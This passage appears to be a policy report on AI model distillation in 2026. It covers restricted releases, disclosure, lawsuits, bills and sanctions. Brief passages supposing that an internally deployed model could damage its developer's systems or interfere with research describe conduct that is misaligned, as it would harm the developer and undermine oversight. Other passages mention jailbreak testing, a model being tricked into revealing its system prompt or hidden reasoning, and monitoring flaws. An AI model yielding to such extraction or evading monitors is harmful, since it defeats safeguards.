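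The Chinese labs that American companies accuse of copying now restrict some of their own models, but mostly to control who sells them. Alibaba has published many Qwen models but has offered Qwen3-Max, its September 2025 flagship, only as a service. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights but negotiated a share of cloud companies' revenue from it. Zhipu released the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash under the permissive MIT licence on 26 August 2026. Two days later, according to *The Great Segmentation*, it put its flagship behind "a $10b host-revenue review", which seems to mean very large hosting companies need Zhipu's approval. Llama's licence had a similar clause for companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

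These hosting terms fit Teece's theory, since a cloud company with more computers and customers can earn more from public weights than the model's developer does. The terms do little to stop a small lab from training on the model's answers, but such a lab is a lesser threat.

### What technical reports leave out

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the mixture of data used to train it. Its GPT-4 report of March 2023 withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and methods, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Stanford had announced Alpaca only a day earlier, so cheap imitation is very unlikely to have caused the change. Such details also don't help a distiller much, since training on a model's answers doesn't require knowing its size. They are more useful to a rival building a model from scratch.

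Anthropic is similarly brief about training. The Mythos Preview system card says in one sentence that the training data came from public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other, unnamed models. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in an AI newsletter, lists the size, architecture and training methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed. Anthropic has become more open about how its models behave. It published detailed safety tests for Mythos Preview in its first system card for a model that the public couldn't use.

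The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a research project led from Stanford, scores companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and how people use their models. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed some questions and added companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the fall partly reflects those changes. The index also measures only what companies publish, so it can't show whether a company withholds information because it fears distillation or because it fears lawsuits over its training data.

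### What restricted release does for safety

A narrow release improves safety mainly by giving defenders time to fix their software. For Mythos, this period was fairly short. By October, according to Constantin, Anthropic was saying that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Zhipu had introduced that generation of models in late August, less than five months after the Glasswing announcement.

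The head start may have been even smaller for some tasks. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) notes that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. But this doesn't show that those models could have replaced Mythos, because recognising a flaw that somebody has already described is easier than finding it in millions of lines of code.

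Defenders also had to obtain access. At first, JPMorgan Chase was the only bank that had it. By early June, after organisations had lobbied for two months to be included, Anthropic had expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A small hospital may run the same vulnerable software as a bank but have no one to lobby for it, though it still benefits if a Glasswing partner fixes that software for everyone.

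*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the costs and benefits of withholding open weights, suggests keeping records of restricted access, including which defenders received a model, how long they took to install fixes, and how often the provider refused legitimate security work. Without such records, nobody can tell whether restricted access gave defenders a head start or was a privilege that protected no one.

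Unauthorized users can also get into a restricted release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. The breach was tiny compared with a distillation campaign, but one skilled criminal could do serious damage without collecting millions of answers.

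Having fewer users also means fewer people look for faults. Anthropic said its bug bounty and threat intelligence for Mythos Preview would be based on its generally available models. Researchers outside the programme couldn't study Mythos. *Too dangerous to release*, a news feature, reports that scientists have long argued that openness about models benefits research. It also quotes an AI-safety researcher at the Alan Turing Institute who expects other companies to adopt Anthropic's approach.

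Official testers depend on the developer's permission. Before Fable 5's launch, the UK AI Security Institute made progress in a brief test towards a universal jailbreak, a way to defeat a model's safeguards on almost any request. Other outside testers had found none on long tasks. Three months later Anthropic reportedly declined to give the institute Mythos 5.1 before release, even though the institute had come closest to breaking its safeguards and Anthropic gave similar American organisations access. Kelly calls this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. Fear of copying would be a strange reason to exclude a government evaluator, and the institute did test a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 that autumn.

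A developer's staff may also use a model for months before the public can. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview for 42 days before its announcement, and 105 days passed before the public got Fable 5. METR (2026) dates its observations of Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, 47 days before that model's launch. During such periods, a model may work on the company's own code and research while few outsiders know what it can do. Somebody could misuse the model, and the model itself could damage the company's systems or interfere with its research.

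Anthropic took this seriously enough to hold, for the first time, a 24-hour alignment review before giving staff wide access to a model, Mythos Preview. It also admitted that late in its evaluation it found mistakes that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and to trust its monitoring of the model's reasoning too much. Outside testers might have found some of these mistakes sooner.

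METR tested Mythos 5.2 through an API, with some additional information from Anthropic, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text, so the summary was not fully independent. METR received much more internal information for a broader assessment of AI research at Anthropic, which was published in November.

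## What courts and governments have done about distillation

A developer can ban a distiller or withhold a release, but it needs a court or a government to make the distiller pay damages or stop selling the student model. Under American law, a developer might be able to sue over output distillation for breach of contract, copyright infringement, theft of trade secrets or computer misuse. No frontier lab appears to have sued a distiller on any of these grounds by early December 2026.

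### Breach of contract

A plaintiff in a contract case has to show that there was an agreement, that the defendant broke it, and that the plaintiff lost something as a result. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, and anyone who opens an account accepts those terms. A company that signed up in its own name and then trained a rival model on those answers would have a weak defence.

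The accused labs rarely sign up in their own names. If Moonshot reaches Claude through a proxy reseller, the reseller accepted the terms, and Anthropic would have to prove that the reseller was acting for Moonshot. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, so it may never have agreed to any terms.

The loss is also hard to prove. Many copiers paid for their answers, so Anthropic's loss is the business that later went to a better student model. The size of that loss depends on how much the copied answers improved the student, which nobody outside the copying lab has measured. A company can avoid this problem by fixing damages in advance. Since 2024, the social network X has set them at $15,000 per million posts for anyone who collects more than a million in a day. At that rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cost it about $2.3 million, which would hardly deter a company of its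 size. Courts generally refuse to enforce a much larger sum unless it is a reasonable estimate of the harm.

Copyright law can also block a contract claim. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed X's claims against Bright Data, a company that collects data from websites. X didn't own its users' posts, and the judge thought X was using its terms of service to create a private version of copyright over them. A distiller could make a similar argument about a chatbot's answers.

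A lab that won damages from a Chinese company might still struggle to collect them, because Chinese courts have enforced few American judgments. Alibaba is more exposed than most because it has shares listed in New York and runs data centres in the United States, but a smaller Chinese company may have no American assets to seize.

### Copyright and the ROSS ruling

A copyright plaintiff must own a valid copyright and show that the defendant copied protected expression. American copyright law protects only works with a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in March 2025, when it refused to let the computer scientist Stephen Thaler register an image with his AI system as its author. Sokhansanj explains that copyright protects text from a model only if a person contributed enough to it. Copyright can also protect a model's software code, but distillation doesn't copy that code.

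OpenAI and Anthropic have also weakened their own position by assigning whatever rights they have in an answer to the customer who asked for it, because businesses want to own what they pay for. If courts did start protecting such answers, the owner would usually be the customer, who in a distillation case is the one doing the copying.

A recent ruling helps the labs less than it appears to. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors summarise the points of law in court decisions in short notes called headnotes. Thomson Reuters refused to license Westlaw's material to ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that wanted to train a rival search tool on it. ROSS then bought about 25,000 questions and answers from another company, whose lawyers had written them using Westlaw's headnotes. In February 2025 a trial judge found that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes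 and rejected its defence of fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that ROSS's copying was not fair use, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, a November survey in The Rio Times. Fair use depends on the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. The market factor weighed against ROSS because it was building a substitute for Westlaw.

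A frontier lab would recognise the story, in which a company trains a competing product on an established firm's work, through an intermediary, after being refused permission. But the legal position differs in ways that matter more than the resemblance:

| | ROSS | Output distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the training text | Lawyers | A model |
| Who owns any copyright in it | Thomson Reuters | Usually the customer, if anyone |
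| What the new product does | Finds passages in existing court decisions | Writes new text |

Fair use is a defence, so it matters only if the plaintiff has a copyright. The Third Circuit therefore didn't need to decide whether anyone owns a model's answers. It also distinguished ROSS's search tool from generative AI. Two California judges had found in June 2025 that AI companies' training on books was fair use, and Third Circuit decisions don't bind courts there.

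The labs might not want a broader ruling. If courts held that training any competing product on somebody else's text was unfair, OpenAI and Anthropic would gain little against distillers, because the text distillers copy has no human author. The labs would also be much more vulnerable to claims from newspapers and novelists.

### Trade secrets and the value of hiding things

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner can sue someone who gets it by improper means. Under federal law, improper means include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering, which is working out how a product was made by studying it.

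Opening thousands of accounts under false names to distill a model is misrepresentation, but studying the model's answers resembles reverse engineering. The larger problem for a lab is that it can't easily call those answers secret, since anyone with an account can get them.

*Compulife v. Newman* is the most useful precedent for a lab. Compulife kept a database of life insurance rates and let the public look up quotes on its website. A hacker working for a competitor used a program to collect more than 43 million quotes. In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit held that the database as a whole could remain secret even though individual quotes were public, so taking enough quotes might amount to taking the database. It upheld a finding of liability in 2024.

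Each insurance quote in *Compulife* was an entry in the company's database, so somebody who collected enough of them had a copy of part of it. Claude's answers are not pieces of its weights, and a student model trained on them ends up with different weights. That difference would weaken a lab's argument that 151 million answers together give away its model, even if a single answer gives away nothing. Sokhansanj treats *Compulife* as the outer limit of the trade secret argument and notes that the case also involved allegations of copied software code.

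Sokhansanj concedes that hidden reasoning makes a better trade secret than ordinary answers, and copiers have been trying to obtain it. Encrypting the reasoning is fairly obviously a step to keep it secret, and tricking the model into writing it out is at least arguably improper. A defendant would reply that a safeguard that failed in more than half of OpenAI's own tests on GPT-6 Astra isn't a reasonable precaution, though the law doesn't require perfect security.

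Trade secret law gives labs a legal reason to hide more, besides the technical one. A developer that shows everyone its model's reasoning can't sue over it as a trade secret, but one that encrypts the reasoning might be able to, even if copiers still get some of it.

Courts have had little chance to consider the question. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system that answers doctors' medical questions, sued a Canadian rival called Pathway Medical. It alleged that Pathway had used someone else's medical credentials to gain access to the system and manipulated it into revealing its system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide its answers. Sokhansanj, apparently referring to this case, notes that observers thought the trade secret claim highly questionable and that the parties settled before a court ruled on it. A ruling might not have helped distillation plaintiffs much,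 since a system prompt is a document that a person wrote and could keep secret.

### Computer misuse

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it illegal to obtain information from a computer by accessing it without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. It allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits.

The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. A police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use for police work. The Court held that he hadn't violated the law, because he was entitled to access that part of the system and his motive was irrelevant. A paying customer who trains a competing model is in a similar position, since their account gives them access even though the terms forbid using it for that purpose.

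Evading a barrier is more serious. In *United States v. Cuomo*, as Sokhansanj describes it, the defendants got past the identity check on a public state website by entering other people's credentials. The Second Circuit upheld their convictions. An older case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, also resembles what labs face. Facebook told a company to stop collecting data from its site and blocked the company's internet addresses, but the company got round the block. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that this continued access was unauthorised.

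Judging from these cases, the CFAA claim depends on how the copier got in:

- A customer uses a genuine account but breaks the rule against training competitors. This is probably not a violation.
- A customer lies about their name or country when signing up. This is uncertain, because almost anyone who tells the right lie can get an account.
- A copier whose accounts the lab has banned comes back under new names. This looks more like *Power Ventures*.
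- A copier uses a stolen API key. This is closest to *Cuomo*, because the credentials belong to someone else.

The CFAA is therefore the best fit for the conduct that Anthropic and OpenAI complain about. A private plaintiff usually has to show losses of at least $5,000 in a year, and a large investigation would easily cost more than that. But the law mainly covers harm to computers and the cost of responding to an intrusion, so a lab that won would probably recover the cost of its investigators' time but not its lost sales.

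### Why the labs have gone to Congress instead

Anthropic announced no lawsuits against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax when it named them in February, Lichtenberg reported at the time. It took its complaint about Alibaba to US senators, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). A former research head at SenseTime nevertheless complained that Anthropic was using litigation to protect its monopoly, as quoted in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

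The labs haven't explained why they don't sue, but there are plausible reasons. A plaintiff has to produce evidence, and OpenAI has declined, for security reasons, to publish its evidence about Moonshot. The defendant could demand documents about how the plaintiff collected its own training data. And a lab that lost would have established that distillation is lawful, which is worse for it than the present uncertainty.

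An American company would be easier to sue than a foreign one. xAI, for example, has offices and assets in the United States, and Musk testified that it had partly distilled OpenAI's models. But OpenAI would have to explain why it objected to a practice that Musk described as universal and that some of OpenAI's own customers probably engage in.

### The April memorandum

On 23 April 2026 the White House's science and technology office issued the Kratsios memorandum, formally National Security and Technology Memorandum 4. It found that foreign groups, mainly in China, were running deliberate campaigns to distil American models. According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, the administration planned to share information with AI companies about attempted copying, help them coordinate their defences, develop best practices with them,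 and explore ways to hold foreign copiers accountable.

The administration made some progress on the first and third items in September, when US agencies published their advisory on Chinese copying, which included advice for companies. As of August, the antitrust authorities had still not provided legal guidance on coordination. On accountability, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that the government had neither put any company on a trade blacklist over distillation nor issued a comprehensive new policy on it.

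A House committee report from the same month as the memorandum shows how common unauthorised access had become. Vendors on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, openly resold accounts for American models, according to ASIS International. Claude seemed to be the most popular, and top listings showed 50,000 transactions and 7,000 repeat purchases. Software that reroutes requests to American models was also freely available, and people had copied and modified two of the public repositories about 11,000 times. Many of the buyers presumably just wanted to use Claude, so enforcing any penalty against distillers would require telling them apart from ordinary users.

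### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

The US Congress is considering several bills on distillation. The furthest along is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later.

As introduced, the bill applies to a "model extraction attack", meaning unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The extraction must also get round an access control, use false or unauthorised credentials, or violate terms that specifically forbid training other models on the outputs. A foreign company that used its real name and paid for access could therefore still meet this definition by violating such terms.

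The bill's definition also extends beyond China. It covers companies based in or controlled from "countries of concern", and any foreign person who carries out such an attack. It would cover a French start-up that trained a coding assistant on GPT's answers, but not an American start-up that did the same. CNAS's definition is much narrower, covering only copying for foreign adversaries and their companies.

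Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, structure, focus on particular abilities, or timing relative to another model's development, or from the use of coordinated accounts. A foreign research group running a large benchmark would show some of these signs. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) supports the bill but wants changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research.

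If the bill became law, it would work in stages:

1. Within 180 days, the State Department would identify the attackers and the networks that supply them with fraudulent accounts.
2. The State Department would publish a list of attackers. Within 210 days, the Commerce Department would publish advice on how to detect and prevent such attacks.
3. A committee of agencies would vote on whether to put attackers on the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the companies on it.
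4. The president could freeze attackers' property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with them.

The penalties in this text are optional, because the committee must vote but can vote no, and the president "may" impose sanctions. The vote is also required only for those identified after the first assessment is complete. On a literal reading, a lab named in that assessment for its 2026 campaigns wouldn't automatically face one. The bill also doesn't give developers a new right to sue.

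In *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expected the bill to affect very few additional people and companies. It reviewed the version that the committee approved, under which attackers "would be subject to" export controls and sanctions, and put the cost at $35 million through 2031, including five full-time employees. A few companies could still account for most of the copying. Alibaba alone made more exchanges with Claude between May and July than all the other labs that Anthropic counted in September.

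The bill still wasn't law in mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged Washington to pass it. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, a student magazine article, Hansen argues that the bill would give the United States time to develop its models safely. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to start again in the next one.

A stricter Senate bill, the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act, would require the government to publish a list of foreign distillers. The Commerce Department would then impose export controls on them and the Treasury would impose financial sanctions, according to Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026). Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the bill on 5 August, and the Senate sent it to the Banking Committee. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, is one of the four, according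 to the Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026).

In October two House members proposed a much milder measure, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on. One sponsor, Pat Harrigan, thinks China may be deliberately staying six to 12 months behind while American companies exhaust their money, and copying their work for 5% to 10% of the cost. Harrigan is guessing about China's strategy and gives no evidence for the percentages.

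### From accusing Moonshot to punishing it

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July made distillation an urgent political issue. Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the release had compressed a year of unsettled arguments about AI policy into a single news cycle. That month, Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable to develop K3. The accusation had no legal effect by itself, and it looked doubtful after Anthropic said in September that Moonshot had mostly used Opus.

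The government can still put an accused company on the Entity List, which requires only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company is acting against American security or foreign policy. Just Security argues that the public record on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax already meets this standard. It recommends adding the labs to the Entity List first, then sanctioning the people and proxy services involved and cutting off access to American cloud computing. The government would freeze the labs' assets only if they kept distilling American models. At each stage, it would tell the labs what they had to do to have the penalties lifted.

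The government put Zhipu, one of the accused labs, on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu still queried Claude millions of times in the summer of 2026, by Anthropic's count, and kept releasing strong models. So a listing doesn't physically prevent distillation. But because Zhipu was listed for something else, it had no reason to think that not querying Claude would get it off the list. A listing tied to distillation might give a lab more reason to stop.

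Listed companies can also move their work to new subsidiaries, sometimes within weeks. A Commerce Department rule extends restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one, but the government had suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China. In January the government had also made it easier for Chinese companies to buy certain advanced chips. Officials were evidently weighing their concern about distillation against other aims in their dealings with Beijing.

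Prosecutors could charge individuals under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or economic espionage laws, but no prosecution for distillation is publicly known. According to Just Security, an indictment of someone in China would be hard to enforce whichever law prosecutors used.

China has warned that it will take countermeasures against any attempt to constrain its AI models, Martindale reported on 18 September. American labs sell so little in China that Beijing can't hurt them much directly. Just Security expects Beijing to restrict exports of critical minerals instead, as it has done before. The United States can't separate heavy rare earths in meaningful quantities, so punishing a chatbot company could hurt manufacturers that need them. This may be one reason the US government has accused so many companies of distillation but listed none of them for it.

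Some Chinese companies may not need the threat of sanctions to keep them from distilling rival models. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly forbade its researchers to do so in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). If so, he did this years before anyone in Washington threatened sanctions over distillation.

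### Antitrust law and cooperation between labs

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or jointly limit output, as illegal almost automatically. They judge others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Sharing a warning about a fraudulent account is probably legal, but a cautious company lawyer may not want to promise that. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from even clearly beneficial cooperation.

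Fear of breaching antitrust law has affected the labs' joint work on distillation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum. He said that antitrust law had made members cautious about even discussing ways to detect copying, and that they hadn't yet talked about countering it. The information-sharing that the labs announced is therefore narrower than it sounds. The Forum would benefit from an antitrust exemption, and rivalry probably discourages sharing too. But the testimony is specific and somewhat embarrassing for the Forum, which makes it more credible.

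The legal position became less clear in late 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The two agencies had dealt with a similar worry in 2014 by declaring that antitrust law shouldn't stop companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Congress added a formal exemption the next year, but wrote it for conventional cybersecurity and has extended it only through 30 September 2026.

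A bipartisan group introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July to create a similar exemption for AI. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks had already tried to add the idea to the annual defence bill through an amendment (Congressional Record, 2026). Representative Bob Latta offered similar language in the House (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). The Just Security article was written by advocates of the proposal, who developed an earlier version and advised the sponsors.

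The Senate amendment would protect two activities. Companies could share information and assistance to reduce serious AI risks. Such risks include the systematic querying of models for the benefit of China or another listed country. Companies could also agree to delay or limit a model's release, if they told the attorney general first.

The case for joint delay is simple. Suppose several labs have similar models, lab $i$ releases its model after $d_i$ months, and a distiller needs $c$ months of access. A copy can then appear after

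$$\min(d_1, d_2, \ldots, d_n) + c$$

A distiller that needs four months to copy a model will have its copy in month four if one of three labs releases immediately, but not until month ten if all three wait six months. Delay is a poor way for one company to protect its sales, but a joint delay could give hospitals and power companies six more months to repair their software. Courts might treat a joint delay as an illegal limit on output because it would also deprive customers of competing products for six months.

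The amendment's safeguards may be too strict for distillation. A company would have to prove that it acted for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a security risk, with no more than an insubstantial part of the effort serving other purposes. But stopping a distiller also protects revenue, as a plaintiff would surely argue. The information-sharing provision doesn't permit boycotts, so if several labs ban the same customer because of a shared list, that customer may call the ban a boycott, and a court might sympathize if the customer is innocent.

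### What took effect

Most of the year's activity consisted of proposals, advice and accusations.

| Step in 2026 | Date | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Introduced 15 April | None; a House committee approved it |
| White House memorandum | 23 April | Set policy; no penalties for copiers |
| Export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June | In force for 18 days |
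| Kratsios's accusation against Moonshot | July | None |
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Introduced 23 July | None |
| BLADE Act | Introduced 5 August | None; sent to committee |
| Advisory by US agencies | September | None; advice to companies |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Announced 22 October | None |
| Entity listing for distillation | Proposed | None by mid-October |
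| Lawsuit by a frontier lab against a distiller | None known | None |

The measure with the clearest legal force restricted an American company, Anthropic, over jailbreaks. While Anthropic had Fable and Mythos suspended for everyone, nobody could distil them because nobody could use them at all.

Nobody has published evidence that any of these steps reduced copying. The Alibaba campaign that Anthropic reported in June began on 22 April, the day the House committee voted and the day before the White House issued its memorandum. Anthropic later counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba from May to July, more than nine times the total for all three labs in its February report. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but there is little sign that the copiers were deterred.

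The labs credit their own technical measures with much more. Anthropic reports cutting the amount of data that copiers collect by roughly 90% or more, and OpenAI reports that almost every extraction attempt in its tests failed against its newest model. Fear of sanctions could account for some of Anthropic's reduction, since talk of putting Chinese labs on the Entity List was spreading in the same months. It can't explain OpenAI's result, because OpenAI's own staff made the attempts.

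### Whether developers need new rights

If existing legal claims don't fit distillation well, Congress could create a better one. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2025 that Congress "criminalize intentional distillation that violates terms of service", Just Security reports. Others might prefer a property right that lets developers sue anyone who uses their models' answers to train a competing model.

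A property right in model outputs would apply to anyone who used them. Contracts bind customers, and the CFAA applies to people who get past a barrier, so a lab that buys transcripts from a vendor may fall under neither. A property right would also let a developer sue without proving who was behind each of 25,000 accounts.

A right against distillation needn't last long. In 1918 the Supreme Court stopped International News Service from rewriting Associated Press reports and selling them to newspapers while the news was still fresh. The ruling gave the Associated Press time to profit from the news it had paid to gather, but not permanent ownership of the facts. A right lasting six months or a year could similarly protect a developer's lead, and competitors could learn freely from the model afterwards.

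Experience with new rights of this kind isn't encouraging. The European Union created a special right in databases in 1996 to encourage companies to invest in them. The European Commission reviewed the right in 2005 and couldn't show that it had increased database production.

Enforcement is a bigger problem. A Chinese lab that ignores Anthropic's contract can also ignore its property right, and damages would be just as hard to collect through an American court. Developers could easily sue only American start-ups, universities and each other. All of them would also have to worry about infringing by accident, since web pages collected for training can contain a chatbot's answers, as DeepSeek found.

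Sokhansanj also worries that such a right might be created with little debate over whether anyone should own what can be learned from a model's answers. If Congress or prosecutors define distillation as trade secret theft in order to punish Chinese labs, private companies could later use that definition against ordinary competitors.

Policing access also leaves gaps, since CNAS thinks proxy resellers can hide copying in normal traffic, and buying transcripts avoids access controls altogether. Congress could pass a narrower law against buying transcripts that the buyer knows were obtained through fraudulent accounts. A developer could then sue SenseTime's suppliers, and SenseTime too if it knew where the text came from, but someone who trained on a web page that happened to contain a chatbot's answer would not be liable. The labs could also test existing law by bringing a CFAA case against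 a proxy service that kept returning after a ban, ideally one with assets in the United States.
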